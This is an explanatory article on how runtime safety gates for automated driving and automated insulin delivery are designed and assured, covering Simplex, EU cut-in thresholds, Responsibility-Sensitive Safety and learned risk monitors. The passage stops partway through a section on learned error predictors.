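# Assurance of learned runtime risk monitors in automated driving and medical devices

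## What is a runtime gate, and what does it mean to assure one?

A runtime gate is a component of an automated machine that checks each action the control software proposes, then permits, blocks or replaces it before the machine acts. Engineers add gates because they often cannot fully verify the control software itself, especially when it contains neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written instructions. A gate may check a lane change in an automated car, for example, or a dose in an automated insulin pump. Some gates apply a rule that an engineer wrote in advance, such as a minimum time to collision. Others use a model learned from data. It is much less clear how to show that a learned gate is good enough, particularly if no person confirms the actions it permits.

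### A merge and a dose

Suppose a self-driving car is behind a slow lorry, and its controller, the component that proposes actions, proposes to merge into the next lane. A van in that lane is 30 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second, so the two would touch in three seconds if neither changed speed. The car's gate has a written minimum of four seconds, so it blocks the merge. The car then uses its fallback, which is to stay in its lane and slow down behind the lorry.

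The car cannot always stay put. If a camera fails halfway through the merge, it needs another fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives the obvious one, which is to steer to the side of the road and stop. The stable, stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre is called a "minimal risk condition". A car on the hard shoulder still carries some risk, and a car stopped in a live lane carries a good deal.

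The insulin pump works on a slower timescale. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes, and after a meal the controller might propose three units of insulin. Insulin acts for hours, so a dose that suits the present reading can be too much when added to the last one. Some systems therefore cap "insulin on board", the amount already delivered and still active. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, adjust such a cap through the day to keep the controller from overreacting. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes a system with a learned dose calculator and a similar safety layer, which suspends delivery as the estimated insulin on board nears the cap.

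The pump's fallback is to suspend insulin delivery. It cannot remove insulin already in the body, and if it withholds insulin for too long, glucose rises to dangerously high levels. US regulators use "fallback" more narrowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on devices that measure a bodily variable and adjust treatment automatically. According to a summary by RegDesk, a consultancy, "fallback mode" is the state such a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A gate can also block a dose when the device has no fault.

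### The Simplex architecture

This scheme of controller, gate and fallback descends from the Simplex architecture, which *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented as a way to upgrade software in plants that had to keep running. The standard protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and take the majority output. This made upgrades nearly impossible, because a new version had no effect until it ran on most of the computers, and by then a single bug in it could bring the system down. Simplex instead allows different programs to run side by side, so that a simple, trusted program can take over from a complex, untrusted one.

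Sha later called this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. One example is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, yet the pump has to be certifiably safe whatever the patient does. Another is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 with more than 25 years of service. The new software should keep the aircraft inside the envelope where the old laws could stabilize it.

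A gate that only checked whether the next instant was harmless would act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. So the gate takes the current state and the proposed action, predicts the state that would follow, and checks whether the fallback, started from there, could still keep the system within its limits. If it could, the gate allows the action. If not, the gate starts the fallback immediately, while it can still succeed. The right limit for a gate therefore depends on its fallback, so a car with worse brakes needs an earlier limit. Hobbs and colleagues show that a gate built this way keeps the system safe whatever the controller proposes. Their result applies to the mathematical model that the gate uses for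 its predictions, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine behaves significantly differently.

Aviation adopted the idea as run-time assurance. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its history from papers on Simplex in 1998 and 2001, through a 2013 US Air Force Research Laboratory study, to a standard for unmanned aircraft that the standards body ASTM published in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which the developer produces the evidence for each component before it flies. One run-time assurance system, on the F-16 fighter, detects when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering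 the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the gate and the fallback in a Simplex architecture must reach the assurance level that the controller would otherwise have needed for its job. The controller may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the system safe. Simplex thus shifts the assurance work from the controller to the gate, which is expected to be simpler.

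Mehmood and colleagues go further by allowing the fallback to be a neural network, and even to be wrong, because the gate simulates each backup plan before accepting it and keeps the last plan that passed. Their safety proof covers any controller and any fallback, but it assumes a correct gate. A learned gate therefore introduces uncertainty into the one component that must be correct for the proof to hold.

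### Where learning can enter

"Learned gate" usually means that the risk estimate or the threshold comes from a model trained on data. Trained models can also produce the measurements the gate uses or carry out the fallback it triggers.

The measurements matter most for gates that look as if they contain no learning. A time-to-collision rule is arithmetic that anyone can check, but in an automated car the distance and closing speed may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network misses the van, the rule cannot compute a time to collision, and the merge goes ahead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a pedestrian missing from the software's picture of the scene. Later reasoning can be formally correct about that picture even though it doesn't match the real scene.

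The insulin calculator in *AIDCare*, for example, uses a fixed formula. It divides the carbohydrate in the meal by a ratio that a clinician has set, adds a correction for current glucose, subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses, and caps the result at a maximum dose. But the carbohydrate figure comes from software that analyses an image of the food, and the patient then confirms it. In a hypothetical case with a ratio of one unit per 10 grams, glucose on target, no active insulin and a maximum of 10 units, a 40-gram meal calls for four units. If the software estimates 80 grams and the patient agrees, the formula gives eight units, which is still under the maximum.

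A fixed rule that relies on learned perception is only partly fixed. The limit is still useful because it does not change when someone retrains the network, and an inspector can read it. But evidence about the rule alone does little to show that the whole gate works. If the controller and the gate also use the same camera, glare can hide the van from both at once, which is a common-cause failure. The aviation standard addresses part of this problem by classifying data as assured or unassured and allowing a gate to use unassured data only after conditioning or consistency checks.

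*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses a learned model to estimate risk. In its simulations, insulin controllers that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients, a case of distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the data in training. The paper's remedy forecasts how each candidate dose would affect glucose and penalises doses whose forecast crosses a written limit. This forecast check runs only when current glucose is at least 80 mg/dL. Below 60, a simple rule blocks all insulin and calls for rescue carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, the designers turned the forecast check off because small amounts of noise made it overreact with repeated corrections. The penalties are also finite, so they make a risky dose unlikely but still possible, which means that this part of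 the design is not strictly a gate.

The threshold can instead be learned from data. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), experts write the form of each rule, which names an insulin action to avoid in a given context, and leave the numerical limits blank. An optimisation procedure then sets the limits for each patient, using simulated runs in which injected faults led to harm. The resulting monitor predicted hazards better than the baselines, but its corrective actions prevented the hazard in only 54% of cases, and the design assumes sound sensor data. Zheng and colleagues rightly insist that testing provides only empirical evidence for a threshold, and that writing the threshold into a monitor does not turn that evidence into a guarantee.

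The fallback can also use a learned model. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) combines expert knowledge with learned prediction to choose the corrective insulin action. It reports successful mitigation in 92.8% of simulated cases, against 50.9% for rules alone. This difference is a reason not to assume that the simplest fallback is the safest.

### Wrong permissions and needless blocks

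A gate can fail by letting through an action that is too dangerous (a wrong permission, or missed detection) or by stopping one that is safe (a needless block, or false alarm). The invented counts below describe a gate that blocks a proposed merge whenever the estimated time to collision falls below a threshold. Of the 1,000 proposed merges, 50 are too dangerous and 950 are safe.

| Threshold | Wrong permissions (of 50) | Needless blocks (of 950) | All blocks |
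|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 seconds | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 4 seconds | 3 | 140 | 187 |
| 6 seconds | 1 | 400 | 449 |

Raising the threshold from three seconds to four prevents five more dangerous merges but also blocks 95 more safe ones. Raising it from four to six prevents two more dangerous merges and blocks another 260 safe ones. At four seconds the gate catches 47 of the 50 dangerous merges, but only a quarter of its blocks are warranted because safe merges are much more common. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better measurements or a better risk estimate, and the main reason to use a learned model is that it might provide a better estimate.

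Needless blocks can do harm, which matters when setting a gate's threshold. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and a patient whose pump keeps suspending goes without insulin. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a gate which rejects every new command is trivially safe if it has a safe plan to fall back on, but it is also useless. Needless blocks can also lead people to disable the gate. Hobbs and colleagues recount that during development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The system's requirements accordingly ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Lift doors can be set to reopen more readily, because a needless reopening delays people by only a few seconds and they can take the stairs.

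### Assurance and permission to sell

Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system functions as intended. They distinguish it from verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, and from validation, which checks whether it meets the user's needs. For example, a gate can pass verification against a four-second limit but fail validation because four seconds is the wrong limit for the user's needs.

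Assurance usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For an automated vehicle, much of that environment is its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the designers intend it to drive itself. Evidence from dry motorways does not support a claim about city streets in snow. The acceptance criterion defines "acceptably safe" by fixing how much remaining risk the developer or regulator has agreed to tolerate. It is needed to judge which row of the table is good enough.

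Certification is a narrower finding that a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards. Those criteria must exist first, and for learned components they are partly unwritten. For example, *GURU* (2026) lists a joint SAE and EUROCAE aviation process standard as still in development. Type approval and market clearance are legal permissions. Under type approval, an authority accepts a vehicle type before sale, and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles that conform to it. US market clearance lets a company sell a medical device after the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For closed-loop devices, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives nonbinding recommendations on the testing and design information that should support an application. A product can have one of these permissions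 even if outsiders have very little basis for confidence in its gate, and a developer with a strong safety case may still lack permission to sell.

### Confirming an action and supervising a system

Human confirmation means that a person approves a particular action before the system carries it out, as when a patient must accept a recommended dose. Under supervision, the system acts by default and a person can intervene. The F-16 pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery or turn the system off, but the recovery does not wait for the pilot's consent. A supervisor can also serve as a fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design for a learned autopilot in which the first fallback is a conventional recovery function and the second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

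Both arrangements weaken with habit. RegDesk's summary of the FDA guidance defines automation bias as a tendency to give more credence to automated information without verifying it, and complacency as less frequent or less vigilant monitoring by people who have come to expect few errors. Automation bias can lead people to confirm actions without checking them, and complacency leaves a supervisor looking elsewhere when intervention is needed. Supervision also requires somebody able to act in time. The student pilot in 2016 had full authority to intervene but was unconscious. A sleeping pump user is in much the same position, and if the pump does not wake that person for approval, the gate is the last check on the dose.

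## How are fixed thresholds set and justified in automated driving?

The four-second limit on the merging car was an illustration, not a derived value. Real limits usually come from calculating how much time or distance a vehicle needs to slow down, using assumptions about brakes, reaction times and other drivers. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions rather than the arithmetic.

### The EU rule for cut-ins

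The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the type approval of fully automated vehicles, sets a time to collision (TTC) threshold for cut-ins, where another road user moves into the lane just ahead of a vehicle. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if the TTC is above this threshold when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane.

The figure follows from the stages of an emergency stop. Let v_rel be the closing speed in metres per second. For the first ρ seconds the automated vehicle has not begun to brake, so the gap shrinks by v_rel × ρ metres. The brakes then need τ seconds to build up to full deceleration, β. With a steady build-up, the vehicle sheds half as much speed in that time as full braking would, which is nearly the same as not braking for τ/2 seconds and braking fully after that. This costs another v_rel × τ/2 metres.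 Full braking then removes the closing speed over v_rel²/(2β) metres. Adding the distances and dividing by v_rel gives the time needed:

TTC = v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

The shortcut for the build-up overstates the exact answer by about a thousandth of a second at 60 km/h, which is harmless.

For most vehicles the regulation assumes β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, the terms are 1.39, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to the 1.64 seconds in the regulation's table. For vehicles carrying standing or unbelted passengers, β falls to 2.4 m/s² and τ to 0.12 s. The terms become 3.47, 0.10 and 0.06 seconds, and their total of 3.63 seconds also matches the table. The increase comes from the gentler braking, presumably chosen because a hard stop would throw standing passengers to the floor. The build-up time τ is shorter only because the deceleration rises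 at the same rate in both cases but to a lower value.

The larger figure is more lenient because the vehicle only has to avoid cut-ins that leave more time than that. If another car cuts in with two seconds to spare at 60 km/h, an ordinary automated car must avoid the collision. A shuttle with standing passengers may be unable to, and the rule does not require it to. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the Commission keeps 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing. It has evidently judged that a fall inside the shuttle is better than hitting somebody outside it, a value judgement that could not have come from brake tests.

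The formula also assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed after cutting in. If its driver then brakes, 1.64 seconds is too short. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, but it applies in all environmental conditions. A car cannot brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so a developer would have to make it drive more slowly there or exclude icy roads from its operational design domain.

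This is a performance requirement for the whole vehicle, not a setting for a gate. But a gate can use the same formula to find the last moment when its fallback, full braking, would still work, and then add a margin for measurement error.

The regulation uses different figures when an automated vehicle turns into a road and merges with traffic that has priority, because another driver may have to brake. It allows the approaching driver a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of at most 3 m/s². The van that was 30 metres back and closing at 10 metres per second would use 15 metres reacting and 16.7 metres braking. The total of 31.7 metres exceeds the 30 metres available, so the merge narrowly fails.

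### Who vouches for the numbers?

The regulation states its parameters as assumptions. A manufacturer may use different ones if it documents them, shows that they leave the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service. For scenarios that the regulation does not list, the manufacturer has to back its assumptions with evidence such as data collection campaigns, accident research and studies of real driving behaviour. The approval procedure also includes an overall risk target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept the cut-in formula but exempted automated valet parking from it. At speeds up to 30 km/h, a parking system has to avoid colliding with anything in its path, including road users that cut in.

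Another way to justify a limit is to ask what a good human driver could have done. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, does this with computer models of drivers. According to the EU's Joint Research Centre, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, two such models separate preventable crashes, which the automated system should avoid, from unpreventable ones. Most people understand the standard "as good as a careful driver", but it works only if the models resemble careful drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, concluded that the models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them, partly because they do not reflect how urgent a situation is. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that the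 result also depends on how testers parameterise the scenarios, and that the size of this effect varies with the driver model and the test criteria. A human benchmark therefore also relies on adjustable numbers, which are less visible than an explicit threshold such as a β of 6.

### A safe following distance

Time to collision can miss the danger when two cars travel close together at nearly the same speed. *Vision Zero* (2019) gives the example of a car doing 10 m/s, 3 cm behind another doing 9.99 m/s. The time to collision is three seconds, so an emergency braking system with a typical threshold of one to two seconds would treat this as safe. The EU regulation addresses this by separately requiring the vehicle to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can. In practice, this means setting a minimum following distance.

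Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed an answer at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. It does not promise that a car will never be in a crash, which is impossible for a car boxed in on a motorway. It aims to ensure that the car never causes one. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum gap is

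d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the response time of the rear car;
- a, the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during the response time;
- b_r, the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards;
- b_f, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

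The first two terms together give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming pessimistically that it is accelerating. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the fourth is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s² and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before responding and is then travelling at 21.5 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance drops to 38.5 metres and the required gap to about 24 metres.

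While the gap is at least d_min, the rear car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. Once the gap falls below d_min, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is at least d_min again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses. As with Simplex, the proof holds whatever the controller outputs.

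### What a proof covers

Suppose a developer assumes that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² and keeps the 24-metre gap, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². If the front car makes its hardest stop, the rear car runs into it at about 45 km/h, even though the software has followed the rule exactly. Showing that the rule's assumptions hold on the road therefore takes a different kind of evidence from showing that the code follows the rule.

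A proof can help justify a fixed threshold. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that two cars in the same lane cannot collide if their accelerations stay within the limits set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The central step is to show that the rear car's stopping point always stays behind the front car's. They then narrowed the rule to specific controllers and compiled these to Python, using steps that preserve the proof. This is much stronger than testing, which covers only some situations.

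However, the proof is about a model of two cars, and Strauss and Mitsch say that someone still has to check when the model applies. Their tools generate monitors that compare each observed change in position and speed with the changes the model allows. If the front car brakes harder than b_f, a monitor can flag that the proof no longer applies. But by then the front car is already braking, and the gap between the cars was set on the assumption that it would brake no harder than b_f.

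The second question needs data, and the data support a wide range of answers. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023), funded by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, used three sets of RSS parameters, two of which came from calibrating RSS to recorded human driving by different methods. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead chose its braking value so that the RSS gap roughly matches a German rule of thumb, under which the gap in metres is half the speed in km/h (50 metres at 100 km/h). The table gives the gap RSS requires under each set when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s.

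| Parameter set | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b_r (m/s²) | b_f (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case, weaker brakes | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 43 |
| Worked case, stronger brakes | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| German rule of thumb | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Singh and colleagues, first calibration | 1.924 | 3.805 | 4.585 | 4.585 | 83 |
| Singh and colleagues, second calibration | 0.117 | 4.836 | 7.986 | 8.086 | 4 |
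| Singh and colleagues, third set | 0.75 | 3.805 | 6 | 7 | 31 |

Two calibrations to human driving give gaps of 83 metres and 4 metres. At 20 m/s, a car covers 4 metres in a fifth of a second, and few people would call that a safe distance. Fitting the parameters to real traffic is therefore a weak justification unless the developer also explains what the fit was meant to capture. The same symbol can also have different meanings in different sources. In the original paper, b_r is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to apply, while *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the theory, takes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Comfortable braking is gentler, so the second definition gives longer gaps.

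Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew that much would depend on the parameter values. If b_f is very large, the assumption almost never fails, but the car drives extremely defensively. In the limit, it treats every car ahead as stationary, and the 43-metre gap in the worked case becomes 68 metres. They concluded that regulators should set reasonable values, with separate values for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads.

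### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, is the closest thing to an industry agreement on what automated vehicles should assume about other road users. In an overview, the engineering body IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists the assumptions that a safety model must include for each of a set of driving scenarios. Behind another vehicle, for example, the model must include a maximum braking rate for that vehicle. Near a parked bus or a blind corner, it must allow for road users who are hidden from view. One suggested use of the standard is a monitor, effectively a gate, that checks whether the planner's trajectories are consistent with these assumptions.

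The overview writes the limits as symbols, so others must supply the values. It identifies only two regulatory precedents. Germany lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN lane-keeping rules treat any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure for the front car increases the 43-metre gap to 48 metres. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) has since derived numerical limits for four scenarios from recorded behaviour, and a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values.

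The overview also describes 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk, which seems too strong. Whether a rate is "measurable" depends on how much data someone has collected, and a large enough data set will include nearly anything a car can physically do. The definition does not specify how rare a behavior must be before a developer can ignore it. The overview itself notes that the verification methods have no pass or fail criteria, and the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, puts perception and prediction errors out of scope. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that two vehicles can both conform to the standard and still be unsafe when they meet. IEEE 2846 is useful mainly because it forces developers to write down their assumptions where others can dispute them.

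### How often do fixed rules get it wrong?

An error rate requires knowing which actions really were dangerous, and recorded traffic seldom settles that. Researchers have mostly used substitutes.

One way to test a fixed threshold is to apply it to human drivers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked a formal safe-distance rule, with a one-second reaction time, against traffic recorded in Germany and China. In the German data, drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. A gate with this rule would have blocked those lane changes, though presumably almost all of them ended without a crash. Not all of those blocks would have been needless, because a lane change that relies on the driver behind to brake promptly isn't obviously safe just because the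 driver did. The rate of needless blocks is therefore lower than one in four by some unknown amount.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public driving data and found that just over half of drivers kept strictly to a safe-distance rule, while most of the others deviated only slightly. Some of the worst apparent violations were perception errors, in which the software recorded vehicles as overlapping and the gap therefore counted as zero. A gate using the same data could have braked for a nonexistent collision.

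Fixed rules can be compared with each other without knowing the correct answer. Singh and colleagues ran 33 safety metrics, in up to 51 variants, on German motorway traffic and on 1,366 test-track incidents, 117 of which included collisions. Agreement between pairs of metrics averaged 0.65, where 1 is complete agreement. For metrics with a safe-or-unsafe output, it averaged 0.92 on the incidents and 0.73 on the motorway. Fixed rules therefore agree fairly well when danger is obvious but less well in ordinary traffic, where a gate makes most of its decisions.

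Some of the disagreement had clear causes. The RSS variant with the 1.9-second response time flagged far too many motorway states as unsafe. The metric based on UN Regulation 157 classified every state above 60 km/h with a vehicle ahead as unsafe, which included much of the traffic on a German motorway. In one incident, a metric that allowed for the lead car braking at 6 m/s² predicted an imminent collision, but the lead car never braked at even 1 m/s² and there was no collision. The alarm was false in hindsight, but the metric worked as intended by allowing for hard braking that could have happened.

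### Computing the limit on the spot

A gate can use reachability analysis instead of comparing one quantity with one number. This analysis calculates every state the vehicle might reach in the next few moments, allowing for errors in measurement and in the model of the car. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built such a gate for a one-tenth-scale racing car. It computes the positions that could follow from the proposed action and switches to the fallback if any of them touch an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car.

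A gate based on reachable sets should adapt to a situation better than a single threshold, since it uses the car's actual speed and heading. It still needs numbers chosen in advance, such as how far ahead to look and how much error to allow for. A larger error allowance makes the reachable set bigger and the gate more cautious. The gate also needs an assumption about how other road users will behave. Musau and colleagues assume that an opposing car keeps its speed and direction over the short horizon, which is much less pessimistic than the hard braking assumed in RSS. The guarantee no longer holds if that car swerves or brakes sharply.

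*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) gives the most direct figures on how often a gate needlessly blocks commands, though they come from a simple simulator. The gate predicts several steps ahead and checks distance to collision, time to collision and road margin. It also checks whether the car can still finish its trip without skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. In runs without faults, the share of acceptable commands it rejected rose from 1% when it looked one step ahead to 11% at six steps, then fell to 2% at eight. The averages appear to come from about six runs per setting, so the fall probably means little.

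Tsai and Hariri then injected faulty planner commands. The gates that checked only driving safety detected none of the trip-level faults, because their rules did not cover checkpoints or restricted areas. Adding those checks raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73%. In all 30 trips that still failed, the fallback activated but was not enough, and 24 of them involved a failure of basic driving safety. Better thresholds would not have saved most of those trips, which needed a better or earlier fallback.

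### The case for fixed rules, and the case against

Much of the appeal of a fixed rule is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can recalculate the 1.64 seconds, find the assumption about brakes and object to it. After a crash, an investigator can compare the vehicle's log with the rule to determine whether the gate should have acted. A proof about the rule also remains valid when the controller changes, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that evidence from miles driven must be collected again whenever the planning software changes. A learned gate needs some substitute for these advantages.

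Critics say fixed rules are too conservative, and the lane-change figures partly support them. A car that refuses a quarter of the lane changes people make will hold up traffic and may get stuck on slip roads. Defenders can reply that the rules are conservative because of their parameters, not their form. The EU already varies β with the passengers on board, and RSS could use different braking values for dry and wet roads. *Vision Zero* adds that restoring a safe distance through braking reduces the danger of false positives, presumably because an early response can be mild. Each extra condition makes a rule less cautious where caution isn't needed, but it also makes the rule longer and harder to inspect, and conditions such as a wet road have to be detected.

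The objection that fixed thresholds ignore context is harder to answer. An experienced driver notices that the car ahead is looking for a parking space, or that brake lights have come on three cars further up. The RSS formula uses only two speeds and a gap, so it treats both situations the same as one steady car ahead on an otherwise empty road. It can cover them only by always assuming the worst. Fixed dose limits in insulin pumps have a similar weakness. Ignoring context is arguably the purpose of a backstop, since the controller makes the judgements about context and the gate guards against errors in them. This argument is persuasive for an outer limit that the vehicle rarely reaches, but less so for a gate that must allow or block every merge in heavy traffic.

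The rule also depends on perception, which can miss a van or detect one that isn't there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that developers can validate sensing separately, on large sets of labelled data, and can require at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. That answer relies mostly on the subsystems being independent, because a common cause such as glare makes a miss far more likely than the product of their separate error rates would suggest. A learned gate has the same problem if it uses the same sensors, so this is no reason to prefer one.

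## How does a learned gate estimate risk, and how does it fail?

A learned gate compares a risk score with a threshold. The score may measure how unusual a camera image is, how likely the perception software is to be wrong, or how likely the car is to crash in the next few seconds. The chance of a crash is the most relevant to the gate's decision, but it is also the hardest to learn because crashes are rare. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into scores that require few or no examples of harm.

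### Detectors of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector models what ordinary inputs look like. It takes the same input as the network it monitors, such as a camera image, and can learn from the data used to train the controller's networks, which are the easiest training data to obtain. It needs no examples of failure. One type, the autoencoder, compresses each image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. Another type measures how far the network's internal response to a new image lies from its responses to the training images. Developers often set the threshold so that a chosen percentage of held-out ordinary images pass, such as 95%.

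This works as a safety check only if networks are right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption on three standard image collections in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. For each collection, they assembled nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some showed new kinds of object, some were blurred or brightened, and some contained small changes designed to fool a network. With two network designs, this gave 54 test settings. They then simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and passed every familiar one.

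When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, even the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median setting, because the remaining errors were on familiar images. It did worse on altered images, where it also rejected many that the network had classified correctly. In one example, brightening the images cut a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected all of them would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

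The test images were small pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers, so the percentages are weak evidence about road scenes. The detector was already perfect at spotting unfamiliar images, so a better one would not solve the problem. If a network confidently misreads a van in clear daylight, the detector passes the image because it is familiar. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs. They also raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77% by removing the network's own mistakes from the data used to fit it.

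*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the network normally relies on are absent. This could catch a confident but wrong answer to an ordinary-looking image, but not if those features are present.

### Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate takes its score from the network's own output. An image classifier divides a total of 1 among the possible answers, and the simplest score is one minus the largest share. If a sign reader gives 0.90 to "50 km/h", the score is 0.10. This method needs no extra training, only labelled images to choose a threshold that balances missed errors against rejected correct answers. Another version, which needs more computation, trains several networks from different random starting points and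 uses their disagreement as the score.

Both versions depend on errors coming with low confidence or disagreement, but errors often come with neither. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) note in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that changing conditions can produce overconfident wrong predictions and underconfident right ones. Networks trained on the same images may also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is misleading.

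### Models trained to predict errors

A more direct approach is to record when the controller's software fails and train a second model to predict those failures. The developer first has to define a failure. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) gives the example of a network that predicts a steering angle. Its predictions are always slightly off, so the developer must decide how large an error counts as a failure.

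Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, developed a method of this kind at the universities of York and Oxford. Their example is a network that reads speed-limit signs. They applied artificial haze and blur, each at five strengths, to 4,110 sign images. This produced 25 versions of the whole set, one for each combination, or 102,750 images. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each version and gave every image in that version the same label:

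- at 70% accuracy or more, drive normally (15 versions);
- between 40% and 70%, limit the top speed (7 versions);
- below 40%, hand over to a person or stop (3 versions).

A second network then learned to predict the label from the image alone, and it was right 92% of the time.

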